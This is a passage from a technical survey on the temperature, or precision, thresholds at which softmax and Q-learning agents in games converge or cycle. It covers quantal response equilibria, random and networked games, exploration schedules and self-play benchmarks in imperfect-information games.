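*Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit temperature threshold for mean-field games, in which each agent responds to the overall distribution of a very large population. Above the threshold, the equilibrium distribution is unique and repeated updating converges to it geometrically. The argument resembles Wang's in that a high enough temperature makes the whole feedback loop shrink differences.

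The proof needs a second condition because the population affects how agents move between states as well as what they earn. Whatever an agent does, some minimum share of its next-state probability must follow a common distribution, and the population's effect on movement must be smaller than that share. If movement depends too strongly on the population, the theorem gives no guarantee at any temperature.

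Akbaş and colleagues also prove convergence when agents learn from a simulator. In each round, the algorithm holds the population fixed while soft Q-learning estimates the action values, then updates the population. The bound on the policy's mean squared error contains a factor proportional to λ², so doubling the precision can require four times as many samples. With a fixed number of samples per round, the error bound levels off above zero.

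Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, obtain a related temperature condition for cooperative agents on a network. They show that a softmax policy at temperature T reacts to a change in state by at most L/(2T), where L measures how strongly the scores depend on that state. A high enough temperature can therefore ensure that a disturbance at one agent has little effect on the long-run value at distant agents, provided that the environment does not spread disturbances too strongly. Each agent can then plan using only its neighbours. The result applies to a given set of policies and does not show that learning converges.

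Guarantees for learning in mean-field games usually need strong regularisation, which moves the equilibrium away from Nash. Akbaş and colleagues report that, for games with a finite horizon, one condition requires a temperature that grows with the length of the game. They also cite a proof that computing approximate equilibria in mean-field games is PPAD-complete, and so probably intractable in the worst case, unless the game has helpful structure such as monotonicity.

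## Calculations that raise precision step by step in single games

The proofs so far cover whether play settles at a fixed precision. Compte starts the precision λ at zero and raises it in small steps, letting the agents settle after each step, until they no longer settle. The last precision at which they settle is the game's barrier to learning. A training run that lowers its temperature in stages follows a similar path.

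### Why precision might stop rising

McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that the precision λ reflects experience. A player who has seen an action's payoff many times can estimate it more precisely, so λ should grow with practice and play should approach a Nash equilibrium. Compte objects that experience sharpens estimates only while the other players' behaviour is stationary. Once play starts to cycle, old observations no longer match how opponents behave, so the estimates get worse and λ falls. λ should therefore rise only as far as the stability of play allows.

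The calculation starts from an even mix at λ = 0. At each step it raises λ slightly, applies full replacement from the previous rest point until play settles, and checks that the new rest point is locally stable. The prediction for the game is the QRE at the last stable precision. The game therefore determines λ, whereas economists usually choose it to fit experimental data.

As λ rises from zero, the QRE traces a continuous path from the even mix. The eigenvalues of full replacement determine local stability at each point on the path. They are all zero at λ = 0, where agents play the even mix whatever the others do. Compte proves that, with small enough steps in λ, the calculation gets arbitrarily close to the first precision at which an eigenvalue reaches size 1. On the path up to any lower precision, play that starts within some fixed radius of a QRE returns to it, and small enough steps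 keep each old rest point within that radius of the next one. If the game has only one QRE at every precision, the calculation also can't pass the point where the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1.

A second proof shows that, apart from borderline cases, every game with no pure-strategy equilibrium has a finite barrier. Near an isolated mixed equilibrium, any deviation creates payoff gaps at least proportional to its size, and the softmax multiplies those gaps by λ. At high enough precision, the response is therefore further from the QRE than the deviation was. Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors both have finite barriers, although their equilibria are stable at every precision under gradual adjustment.

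### A four-action game with an unstable range

A barrier can also exist when the game has a pure equilibrium. In Compte's four-action example, both players have the same payoffs, shown here for the player who chooses the row:

| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 | Opponent plays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | θ |
| Action 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
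| Action 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Actions 1, 2 and 3 form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. When θ is below 1, the only pure-strategy equilibrium is for both players to choose action 4. An even mix of actions 1, 2 and 3 is also a Nash equilibrium, because all four actions earn 2/3 against it. But action 4 never earns less than action 1, so players choose it at least as often as action 1 in any QRE, and no QRE lies near the even mix. As action 4 becomes more common, action 1 earns more, because it receives θ against action 4. If enough agents choose action 1, action 2 becomes attractive, which makes action 3 attractive, and so on around the cycle.

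| θ | Play stops settling at λ | Play settles again at λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | never | – |
| 0.5 | 3.02 | 3.24 |
| 0.7 | 2.62 | 7.24 |
| 0.9 | 2.42 | 29 |

Raising θ lowers the barrier only slightly but greatly extends the range above it. At θ = 0.9, action 4 beats action 1 by only 0.1 even when everyone plays action 4, so agents need high precision to distinguish the two.

The prediction is sensitive to small changes in θ near 0.5. At θ = 0.49 there is no barrier, so the probability of action 4 should approach 1. At θ = 0.5 the barrier is 3.02, where the QRE gives action 4 a probability of only 0.44. This change of 0.01 in one payoff barely alters the underlying dynamics. In the middle of the range at θ = 0.5, deviations grow by only about 0.3% per round. Agents who moved 95% of the way to their logit response each round would never meet this barrier.

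The upper ends of these ranges depend on where play starts. Iterating the game from an even mix at θ = 0.9 produces a lasting cycle at λ = 28 and convergence at λ = 29, which matches Compte's figure. But the QRE can become locally stable at a λ well below the one where play from an even mix converges. At θ = 0.7 and λ = 6, its largest eigenvalue is about 0.7, so agents who start nearby return to it. Agents who start from an even mix instead end up in a three-round cycle in which they all choose action 2, then all choose action 3, then split evenly between 1 and 4.

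With full replacement, this cycle can also persist at any λ above the range, even though the pure equilibrium has a stable QRE close to it. After everyone plays action 3, actions 1 and 4 earn the same, so half the agents move to each. Action 2 then earns 1 and action 4 only 0.5, so at high precision nearly everyone moves to action 2.

### Games of undercutting

In Compte's centipede game, two players each choose an exit time from 1 to 100. The pot equals the earlier of the two times. The player who exits first takes a share *a* of the pot and the other takes the rest. If they tie, they split it equally. Each player wants to exit just before the other, which pushes exit times down towards the start, where the pot is almost worthless.

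With a = 0.7, play settles for λ up to 0.3, where the most likely exit time is 42. Above that, the best exit time cycles. At λ = 10, it falls from 60 to 3, then jumps back to 60. Play settles again only at about λ = 30, with a best exit time of 3.

The jump back comes from the large number of late exit times. Suppose the opponent exits at time 3. Also exiting at 3 earns 1.5, and exiting at any of the 97 later times earns 0.9. At λ = 10, the softmax gives each late time a small probability, but these add up to 15%. Against an opponent who plays this mix, waiting until time 50 earns about 4.0 and exiting at 3 earns about 1.4, so the best response moves back to a late exit. At λ = 30, the late times have a combined probability of about one in a million, too little to restart the cycle.

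When the share a of the first player to exit rises from 0.55 to 0.8, the barrier falls from 0.79 to 0.23. The larger share strengthens the incentive to undercut, but the lower precision partly offsets this, so predicted exit times vary less with a than they would at a fixed λ. Halving only one player's payoffs leaves both players' average exit times at about 52.

The traveler's dilemma follows the same pattern. Two players claim amounts between 80 and 200, and both receive the lower claim. The lower claimant also receives a bonus Δ, and the higher claimant pays a penalty Δ. The barrier is 0.31 at Δ = 10 and 0.12 at Δ = 25. The barrier times Δ is about 3 in both cases, so Δ is a natural payoff scale for the barrier in this game.

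Compte also studies auctions in which bidders choose what fraction of their own valuation to bid. In first-price auctions, where only the winner pays, there is no barrier unless valuations are very similar. In one example of an all-pay auction, where losers pay too, the best fraction climbs in steps from 0 to 65% and then returns to 0, because at that point not competing is better.

Adding the standard equilibrium strategy to the all-pay menu does not always help. In one case with fairly similar valuations, this strategy, which bids very little on low valuations, earns 0.18 against itself, while the best fixed fractions earn 0.16. Agents need a high precision to detect such a small gap, and play becomes unstable before precision gets that high. Play converges to the equilibrium strategy when the alternative fractions are more than 0.26 apart, but the strategy ends up with a probability of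 19% when they are 0.1 apart and 10% when they are 0.05 apart. A richer set of strategies can therefore make an equilibrium harder to learn even when it is one of the options.

Compte adds trembles, in which a player who aims for one action sometimes takes a neighbouring one, to check whether the predictions depend on softmax being the only source of error. Trembles usually raise the barrier but barely change the predicted distribution of actions, as long as the barrier stays finite. In the traveler's dilemma at Δ = 10, even large trembles move the most common claim only from 160 to 163.

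### Comparison with laboratory play

The predictions broadly fit experiments with people, though not equally well. In the centipede experiments by McKelvey and Palfrey in 1992 and by Nagel and Tang in 1998, the spread of outcomes is about as wide as predicted, but people exit earlier than predicted. A QRE at a higher λ matches the most common exit point but has too little spread around it. Compte points out that the people in these experiments could have earned more. In the 1992 game, an estimated 63% of first movers planned to exit at their third opportunity, which earned 379 on average against the opponents they faced. Never exiting would have earned 510. Experience might therefore move people towards the prediction, although risk aversion could also explain early exits.

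In the traveler's dilemma, the method's predicted average claims roughly match the data when the bonus is small. When the bonus is large, the method predicts a tail of higher claims, but nearly everyone claims the minimum.

In the 11–20 game, each of two players requests between 11 and 20 units and receives that amount. A player who requests exactly one unit less than the other receives 20 more. Compte's method puts about 70% of requests between 17 and 19 and predicts a higher average request than people made. It fails on a variant of the game in which requests for 20 are more common than it can explain. Compte gets a good fit by assuming that some players naively request 20 and applying the method only to the rest. That assumption is plausible, but it brings back the kind of adjustable parameter that the method was meant to avoid.

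### A shared resource that runs out

All of these barriers arise under full replacement, but the cycles of the feedback-evolving game in *The madness of people*, which occur for λ between about 5.68 and 7.84, arise under gradual logit adjustment, so smaller steps can't remove them. In this game, members of a population either cooperate, which restores a shared resource, or defect, which depletes it. In the numerical example, cooperation restores the resource at 0.8 times the rate at which defection depletes it, so the resource grows only when more than 5/9 (about 56%) of the population cooperates. When the resource is full, defection always has the higher payoff. When it has collapsed, cooperation has the higher payoff if more than a quarter of the population cooperates.

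When precision λ is below about 0.37, choices are so close to random that too few people cooperate and the resource collapses. Above that value, play settles at a rest point where 56% cooperate and some of the resource survives. The surviving share rises with precision, from 39% at λ = 1 to 57% at λ = 5.

At this rest point, cooperation becomes more attractive when more people cooperate. Once this reinforcement outweighs the pull towards the logit response, behaviour moves away from the rest point, and the resource's delayed response to behaviour turns that movement into a cycle.

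When λ rises above about 7.2, a second stable outcome appears, in which few people cooperate and the resource has collapsed. It coexists with the cycle over a short range of λ. At λ = 7.75, for example, some starting points lead to collapse and others to the cycle. Once the cycle disappears, every simulated path ends in collapse. More precision restores convergence, but the original rest point remains unstable and agents settle at a worse one. Judged only by whether play settles, this would be an improvement.

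### The barrier depends on the update rule

Compte acknowledges that using full replacement is controversial and gives two reasons for it. First, smooth adjustment requires the two sides to adjust at coordinated speeds, which agents learning separately may not do. Second, a learning rule that always converges can't show which games are harder to learn. The second reason supports using full replacement to compare how hard games are to learn, but it isn't evidence that any agent learns that way.

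The method also works with partial steps. In the centipede game, when agents move a tenth of the way each round, the barrier rises at every value of a and play shifts towards earlier exits, but games with a larger first-exit share still have lower barriers. Compte concedes that with very small steps, many games would converge to Nash equilibrium and the measure would no longer distinguish them.

In the four-action game, the barrier comes entirely from the update rule. At θ = 0.5 and λ = 3.02, the eigenvalues that reach size 1 are about −0.44 ± 0.90i. Gradual adjustment subtracts 1 from the real part, giving −1.44, so the rest point is stable. For any θ below 1, the real part of such a rotating pair never exceeds 0.4 at any precision, so rotation alone can't destabilise gradual adjustment in this game.

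A game's barrier depends on both the game and the update rule. The feedback-evolving game has a barrier of 5.68 even with infinitely small steps, whereas the barrier in the four-action game at θ = 0.5 disappears when the step falls from 100% to 95%. Reporting the barrier at several step sizes, rather than one, would distinguish these cases.

### What carries over to temperature schedules

A training run that starts at a high temperature and lowers it also follows the QRE path from a nearly even mix of actions. If the policy's step size stays fixed, the path can become unstable before it gets close to a Nash equilibrium. Lowering the temperature more slowly doesn't help, because the instability persists at a fixed temperature. In the centipede game with full replacement, the path is unstable at temperatures from about 3.3 down to about 0.033.

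Raising precision slowly can work worse than starting at the final value. In the four-action game at θ = 0.9, agents who start from an even mix at λ = 30 settle close to the pure equilibrium. Agents who reach λ = 30 by gradually raising their precision start cycling on the way, and if they are in the three-round cycle at λ = 28, they are still in it at 30. Whether agents converge at a given precision can therefore depend on how they reached it.

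Compte's mechanism for limiting precision does not apply to temperature schedules. In that account, unstable play makes estimates worse, which lowers λ and brings play back to the barrier. A schedule has no such feedback unless a designer adds it, for example by pausing the schedule when policies start to oscillate. Because the temperature sets λ, noisier value estimates leave it unchanged, and the agent responds sharply to the wrong values.

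*Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (2026) gives a temperature condition for a rule closer to a learning algorithm. Agents keep a running score for each action, add payoffs to it at rate k, and let old scores decay at rate a. At a rest point, the effective precision is k/(aT), where T is the temperature. The rest point is guaranteed to be locally stable when T > kL/a, where L bounds the strength of the feedback between strategies and payoffs. Lowering T brings the rest point closer to a Nash equilibrium but can break the condition. Reducing k in proportion would restore the condition, but it would also return the effective precision, and so the rest point, to its earlier value. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so play might remain stable at lower temperatures.

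Wang notes that convergence guarantees for exact responses don't by themselves prove convergence when agents estimate payoffs from noisy samples. So a temperature schedule that stays below a game's barrier is not guaranteed to work for agents that learn by trial and error.

In *Learned Collusion* (2023), Compte studies Q-learners whose policies may have a built-in bias towards some actions, such as cooperation, and applies logit response to the choice of bias instead of to individual actions. Compte finds that the biases that are stable when this process converges strongly favour collusion or cooperation across many payoff structures. This stability concerns the selection of learning rules, so it doesn't provide a critical temperature for the Q-learners themselves.

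## Simulations of Q-learning agents in random and networked games

Most of the games in the earlier sections were chosen because they behave in an instructive way. To find out how often a critical precision appears and where it lies, researchers draw payoffs at random, run softmax learners on many such games and count how often play settles. In most of these simulations the agents learn every action's exact expected payoff in every round, so whether play settles depends mostly on the game and the precision.

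### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two Person Game*, studied two learners who play rock-paper-scissors, each with their own small payoff for a tie. If the two tie payoffs sum to zero, the game is zero-sum and the learners show Hamiltonian chaos. Play never settles, and it follows simple loops from some starting points and irregular paths from others. If the tie payoffs don't sum to zero, play goes through chaotic transients, which are irregular stretches that eventually end.

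These learners never forget a payoff, which corresponds to T = 0. Continuous-time Q-learning converges in zero-sum network games at every positive T, so any exploration would make play converge in the zero-sum game. In *Coupled replicator equations for the dynamics of learning in multiagent systems*, Sato and Crutchfield (2003) let the learners forget and still found limit cycles, sudden bursts and chaos in other games. Chaos at a finite precision therefore requires a game that is not purely two-player zero-sum.

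### Two players with fifty actions

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked whether such behaviour is typical. Their softmax agents keep a running score for each action. Each round, they multiply the old score by 1 − α and add the action's current expected payoff. The softmax multiplies the scores by β, so the precision at a rest point is λ = β/α. A longer memory (smaller α) therefore gives higher precision, and α is also the size of each step.

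Each game has two players with 50 actions each and payoffs drawn at random from a normal distribution. The correlation c between the two players' payoffs in the same outcome sets how competitive the game is, from −1 (zero-sum) through 0 (unrelated payoffs) to 1 (identical payoffs). Galla and Farmer fixed β at 0.01, varied α and c, and averaged over at least ten random games per setting. For each run they computed Lyapunov exponents, the rates at which nearby paths separate or converge. The exponents also give the number of dimensions that the long-run motion fills.

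Play settled when the correlation c was near −1 and memory was short, and failed to settle when c was near 0 and memory was long. The unsettled runs ranged from cycles to high-dimensional chaos. In the most irregular runs, an action's probability could stay as low as 10⁻⁷² for long periods and then jump until the agent used the action heavily. The number of dimensions peaked when c was about −0.6, and Galla and Farmer have no explanation for this.

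They conjecture that some games are inherently unlearnable. An observant player could predict an opponent who cycles, but no realistic amount of data would suffice to predict high-dimensional chaos. The conjecture goes well beyond the evidence, since the simulations cover a single family of learning rules. Play also converges in every one of these games when precision is low enough, so the conjecture can only be about learning to play close to a Nash equilibrium.

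### More players

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) extended the experiment to games with up to five players. A game with K players and n actions each has K·nᴷ payoffs, so ten players with ten actions would need 10¹¹ random numbers. To keep every game at about 5,000 payoffs, Sanders, Galla and Farmer simulated 2, 3, 4 and 5 players with 50, 12, 6 and 4 actions respectively. At each combination of memory and correlation, they started play from 500 random points and recorded the share of runs that reached a fixed point.

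The region without convergence grew with the number of players. Zero-sum games with three or more players, unlike those with two, were chaotic over a range of positive T. The convergence proof for zero-sum network games doesn't apply to these games, because each player's payoff depends on the combination of the other players' actions. Sanders and colleagues report that most of the runs that didn't settle were chaotic, but they didn't publish the exponents behind this. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly collapsed to a fixed point, so a shorter simulation would have misclassified them.

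For games with very many actions they calculated the boundary with methods from the physics of disordered materials. The case of unrelated payoffs is simple enough to follow. Choose the unit of payoff so that, against opponents who mix evenly, the payoffs of an agent's actions have a standard deviation of 1. If the opponents concentrate on fewer actions, the payoffs average over fewer combinations and the gaps between them grow. Let q be the average of (n·P(a))² over an agent's actions, which is 1 for an even mix and larger for a concentrated one. The variance of the payoffs is then q^(K−1), and a softmax agent who faces normally distributed payoffs with variance V chooses a mix with q = exp(λ²V). All the agents are statistically alike, so a rest point has to satisfy

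q = exp(λ²·q^(K−1)).

This equation has a solution only if λ²(K − 1) is at most 1/e, where e is 2.718, or in terms of temperature

T ≥ √(e(K − 1)).

At higher precision, more concentrated play creates larger payoff gaps, which concentrate play further. A QRE still exists in every finite game, but play no longer reliably converges to a single one. In two-player games at the threshold, q equals e, so each agent spreads its play over roughly n/e actions, or about 18 out of 50.

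The simulations matched the calculated boundary well for two players with 50 actions. For five players with four actions, the simulated boundary had the right shape but lay at lower exploration rates than calculated. Sanders and colleagues attribute this difference to the small number of actions, and the match in two-player games did improve as they added actions.

The interpretation of this result depends on the payoff unit. Each added player increases the averaging and shrinks the payoff gaps between an agent's actions by a factor of √n, so the theory rescales T to compensate. Undoing the rescaling gives the critical precision for payoffs drawn at random with a standard deviation of 1.

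| Players | Actions each | Critical T, rescaled | Critical λ for the original payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.65 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 12 | 2.33 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.86 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.30 | 4.9 |

With ten actions, the formula gives a critical λ of 1.9 for two players, 4.3 for three and 11 for four, although ten is rather few for a theory of very many actions. By this calculation, agents who keep the same λ would become more stable as players are added, because the payoff gaps shrink and their choices become closer to random. Adding players makes learning less stable only if agents raise λ as the gaps shrink.

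### Coordination games

Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to positively correlated payoffs in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*. They solved the continuous Q-learning equation numerically for games with 2 players and 50 actions, 3 players and 12 actions, and 5 players and 4 actions. For each setting of c and T, they drew 40 games and ran each from 100 random starting points for up to 5,000 time units. They counted a game as having a unique rest point if all 100 end points lay within a relative distance of 0.01 of each other.

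Every setting had a critical exploration rate above which all the runs of a game ended at the same point. Below it, the behaviour depended on the correlation. Positively correlated games had several stable rest points, games with c near 0 sometimes had limit cycles, and negatively correlated games were chaotic. As the number of players grows, the calculated threshold approaches

T = (1 + c)·√(e(K − 1)),

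in the rescaled unit. Games with identical payoffs therefore need twice as much exploration as games with unrelated payoffs. They also need about twice as much as zero-sum games with many players, because payoffs that sum to zero across many players are almost uncorrelated between any two of them. The simulations followed the calculated curve, but the theory again overestimated the threshold, most clearly near c = 0.

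The "extinction" in the title is less well supported. Chan and colleagues argue that, as the number of actions grows, a small share of them (about 0.01% to 1% near the threshold) ends up with almost no probability. In their solution for coordination games, these are the actions with the best random payoffs, because the rest-point equation has no finite solution for them. But the learning equation increases the probability of such actions. For games with unrelated payoffs, they derive extinction at any T below √(3e(K − 1)/2), or 2.02 for two players. That derivation omits the square on a constant, and restoring it lowers the limit to 1.65, which is the convergence threshold. Two-player games simulated at T = 1.79 did show the rarest actions becoming rarer as n rose to 320, so there may be an effect that the theory doesn't explain. The simulated thresholds don't depend on the extinction results.

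Random games are a good way to learn how typical a threshold is, but they can mislead about games with structure. In a random game no two actions resemble each other, whereas in the centipede game or an auction neighbouring actions earn nearly the same, and Compte found that this similarity changes where play becomes unstable. Galla and Farmer also simulated agents that learn from play with sampling noise, and Sanders and colleagues describe the differences as not dramatic. None of these experiments uses neural networks or games with several states.

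### Exploration rates that guarantee convergence

A designer with one particular game in mind would want a guarantee for that game. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, prove that continuous-time Q-learning converges to a unique QRE from any mixed starting point, in any game, if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

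T > δ(K − 1).

Here δ (unrelated to the step size) is the influence bound, the most that one opponent can change the payoff of any one action by switching its own action. In the proof, the entropy bonus must outweigh the combined influence of the K − 1 opponents.

For a random two-player game with 50 actions and a payoff standard deviation of 1, δ is typically a little over 6, while the theory of random games puts the threshold at T = 0.23. The guarantee therefore requires more than 25 times as much exploration as a typical game needs. A proof that covers every game must allow for agents who split their play between two actions, where softmax responds about 25 times as strongly to payoffs as it does when agents play all 50 actions equally often.

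Exploration can also lower the agents' payoffs. Hussain and colleagues prove that in networks of two-player games, play that doesn't converge is at least as good for the group as the equilibrium if each agent's average regret (its shortfall against the best fixed strategy in hindsight) goes to zero and the agents' average strategies approach the equilibrium. In simulations of 35 random games with five or seven players and five actions each, the agents' average total payoff generally fell as T rose, though not in every game. Part of that fall must come from agents choosing more randomly, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of convergence on payoff.

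### Agents on a network

Agents often interact with only a few others. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, therefore studied agents on a network, each playing a separate two-player game with every neighbour but using one strategy for all of them. The full version of that work, *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, gives three conditions, and any one of them guarantees convergence to a unique QRE:

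- each agent's T exceeds its own influence bound times its number of neighbours;
- every T exceeds σ/2 times the largest number of neighbours that any agent has;
- every link carries the same game, and every T exceeds σ/2 times the spectral norm of the network's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere.

The number σ measures how far the players' interests coincide. It is the spectral norm of the matrix formed by adding the two players' payoffs in each outcome. In a zero-sum game σ is zero, so any positive exploration is enough for convergence.

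The total number of agents does not appear in any of the conditions. In a ring, every agent has two neighbours and the spectral norm is 2, whatever the ring's length. In a star, where one central agent plays all the others, the norm is √(K − 1), and in a fully connected network it is K − 1. The table shows the third condition for 15 agents in two games with three actions. One is based on Shapley's cycling game (σ = 2). The other is the rock-paper-scissors game of Sato and colleagues with tie payoffs of 0.01 and −0.05, for which Hussain, Leonte and colleagues give σ as 0.05.

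| Network of 15 agents | Guaranteed above T, Shapley's game | Guaranteed above T, rock-paper-scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.05 |
| Star | 3.7 | 0.09 |
| Fully connected | 14 | 0.35 |

To find the actual convergence boundary, the team ran Q-learning from ten starting points at many values of the exploration rate T, for networks of different sizes. A run counted as converged if every action's probability had a relative variation of at most 0.00001 over the last 2,500 rounds. Consistent with the conditions, the lowest T that passed this test stayed the same as agents were added to a ring, rose in proportion to their number in a fully connected network, and rose more slowly in a star.

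However, a finite learning rate can produce the same pattern, because it creates a threshold even in zero-sum games. For 15 agents learning with α = 0.1 in an exactly zero-sum network of rock-paper-scissors games, the step-size formula from the section on update speed gives thresholds of T = 0.26 for a ring, 0.50 for a star and 1.85 for a fully connected network. These thresholds are also proportional to the spectral norm and are much larger than the continuous-time guarantees for the nearly zero-sum game in the table. Repeating the simulations at several learning rates would separate the two causes.

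Two smaller games show how far the guarantees are from the true thresholds. In both, three agents form a ring, and each agent's payoff depends on its own action and its predecessor's. An agent always earns more by choosing a different action from its predecessor, but with only two actions, all three can't do so at once. In the first game, an agent earns 7 for choosing action 1 when its predecessor chooses 2, 8.5 for choosing 2 when its predecessor chooses 1, 1 if both choose 1, and 0 if both choose 2. In the second game, the corresponding payoffs are 1, 2, 0 and 0.

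| Game | General guarantee, T above | Network guarantee, T above | Local threshold from the eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17 | 8.67 | 1.81 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 0.36 |

The simulations of the first game fit the last column. The team showed runs at T = 0.7, 1.5, 2 and 2.7, which cycled at the low exploration rates and converged from every starting point once the rate was high enough.

Much of the gap is avoidable. The proof uses a lower bound of T on the curvature of the entropy bonus, while Wang's bound is 2T, so the same argument works at half the exploration rate. Ignoring payoff changes common to all of an agent's actions, as Wang does, lowers the guarantees further, to 3.6 for the first game and 0.75 for the second, each about twice the true threshold.

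The full version also describes a way to get closer to a Nash equilibrium. The agents start with enough exploration to satisfy one of the conditions. A central controller then finds the agent that could gain most by deviating from the QRE, lowers that agent's T, lets play settle, and repeats until the convergence test fails. This resembles Compte's method of raising precision until play becomes unstable, except that here each agent has its own precision. In a five-agent ring, the possible gains from deviating fell until the test failed after about 80,000 rounds. In 500 random ring games with 15 agents and two actions, the gains had also fallen when measured after 150,000 rounds. The method needs a controller who can compare agents, and the team tested it only in games with a single state and exact payoffs.

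### Raising exploration and lowering it again

When several rest points exist, the outcome depends on the path of T as well as on its final value. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, worked this out for coordination games with two players and two actions. One of their examples is a stag hunt:

| | Other player hunts | Other player doesn't |
|---|---|---|
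| Hunt | 3 | 0 |
| Don't hunt | 2 | 1.5 |

The players earn 3 each in the equilibrium where both hunt and 1.5 each in the one where neither does. The second is safer, because a player who knows nothing about the other and assumes a 50% chance that they will hunt expects to earn 1.5 by hunting and 1.75 by not hunting. Economists call the safer equilibrium risk-dominant.

If the other player hunts with probability p, the advantage of hunting is 2.5p − 1.5. This is the effort game from the first section with the payoffs multiplied by 2.5 and the two actions exchanged, so the QRE near mutual hunting exists only when λ is above about 2.76, or T below 0.36. If two players start there with little exploration and both raise T past 0.36, that QRE merges with the unstable one and disappears, and play moves to the only remaining QRE, near mutual non-hunting. When T falls back to zero, the hunting QRE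 reappears, but the players are now in the basin of the non-hunting QRE and stay there. Each ends up earning 1.5 instead of the 3 they would have earned at the same final precision if they had kept hunting.

Exploration by one player can be enough to stop the other from hunting. If the second player barely explores and always hunts, the first player's advantage from hunting is 1, so it hunts with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λ)). The second player stops hunting when this probability falls below 60%, which happens when the first player's T exceeds about 2.5.

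Raising and then lowering exploration helps if the safer equilibrium is also the better one. In a second game, this moves players from an equilibrium that gives each a payoff of 1 to one that gives them 1.5 and 1.8. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that, depending on the game, the period of exploration can raise or lower payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor.

In both of these games the players agree on which equilibrium is better, and the QREs for all possible exploration rates form two disconnected surfaces. Once play has dropped off the upper surface, lowering T can't bring it back. If the players prefer different equilibria, as in the battle of the sexes, the surface is connected, and play can end at either equilibrium, depending on how strongly each player explores and when. In one pair of simulations, changing only the second player's exploration schedule changed the outcome.

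Leonardos and Piliouras also simulated a larger game, with two players, ten actions each and a random potential function. They started play from a grid of 100 points, one near each pair of actions. While exploration was low, the runs settled at different local maxima of the potential. At the peak of exploration they all moved to a nearly uniform mix, and as exploration returned to zero they all ended at the same point, because agents that pass through the same rest point and then follow the same schedule must finish together. In this game the common end point was the best one, but that is a single observation, and the stag hunt shows that it need not be.

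## Self-play experiments with neural networks

The agents in the last section were given every action's exact expected payoff in every round. A network that trains by self-play has to estimate payoffs from games against itself, and each update to its weights also changes how it plays in positions other than the ones it just trained on. Researchers have trained many such networks at different temperatures, mostly to find strong players rather than a critical precision. Some researchers check whether the policy settles, some calculate its exploitability, and most count wins against particular opponents. A policy that keeps cycling close to equilibrium can be hard to exploit, and one that settles at a high temperature can be easy to exploit, so a result on one measure doesn't guarantee a similar result on another.

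Convergence also depends on the type of game. In Go and chess, players take turns and see the whole board. Ota and colleagues proved that their update converges at every positive temperature in such games if play ends within a fixed number of moves. Poker and the board game Stratego hide information, so good play has to be unpredictable, and self-play can cycle as it does in matching pennies. A critical precision is therefore more likely in games with hidden information.

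### Two methods from 2022

DeepNash (Perolat and colleagues, 2022) learned to play Stratego, in which each player has 40 pieces whose identities are hidden from the opponent. Training penalizes a player for departing from a reference policy and updates that policy from time to time, as in the method described in the section on update speed. According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), industrial work on Stratego took several years and cost millions of dollars in computation, and the best human players remained stronger. Match results measure how well an agent plays, but they don't show how small the penalty can be before training starts to cycle.

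In the same year, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues trained neural networks with magnetic mirror descent, the update with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. In two larger games, they trained an opponent to beat the finished network and measured how much it won. After 10 million training steps, the opponent won about 0.15 per game at hidden-move tic-tac-toe and 0.20 at hidden-move Hex, where a win is worth 1. A trained opponent can miss weaknesses, so these figures are lower bounds on exploitability. Because the weights on the penalty and bonus followed a schedule, the tests don't isolate the effect of temperature.

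### Seven thousand runs on five games

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that ordinary policy-gradient training could do as well as specialised game-theoretic methods if tuned properly. To test this, they wrote code that computes exact best responses in five fairly large two-player zero-sum games. One is a bluffing game with dice, and the other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex on a 3×3 board in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million information sets (situations that a player can tell apart), compared with 936 in Leduc poker, a common test game.

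They trained seven algorithms on each game. For each algorithm and game, they drew 50 random combinations of settings and ran each one three times for 10 million steps. They then retrained the five best combinations ten more times with new random seeds, so that lucky runs wouldn't inflate the results. In total, they tested 350 combinations per game in 7,000 runs, which took over 345,000 hours of processor time.

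| Family | Algorithm | Exploitability compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| General policy gradients | PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent | Lowest, and roughly equal to one another |
| Moving reference policy | R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash | Matched the lowest in a few cases, usually higher |
| Fictitious play | NFSP | Matched the lowest in a few cases, usually higher |
| Double oracle | PSRO | High in most games, though some runs solved one of the Hex games exactly |
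| Counterfactual regret minimisation | ESCHER | High in all five games |

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy, and PPG is a variant of it. Double oracle methods build a list of strategies by repeatedly adding a best response to the current mix. In the Hex game that PSRO sometimes solved, the first player has a fixed winning strategy and so doesn't need to randomise.

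Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge limits to their comparison. Four of the games resemble one another, and the study includes only one version of each rival method, although dozens exist. In preliminary experiments all the algorithms kept improving after 10 million steps, so the scores come from unfinished training. The study measured exploitability, and a policy with a low score may still have been changing.

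### The best entropy weights

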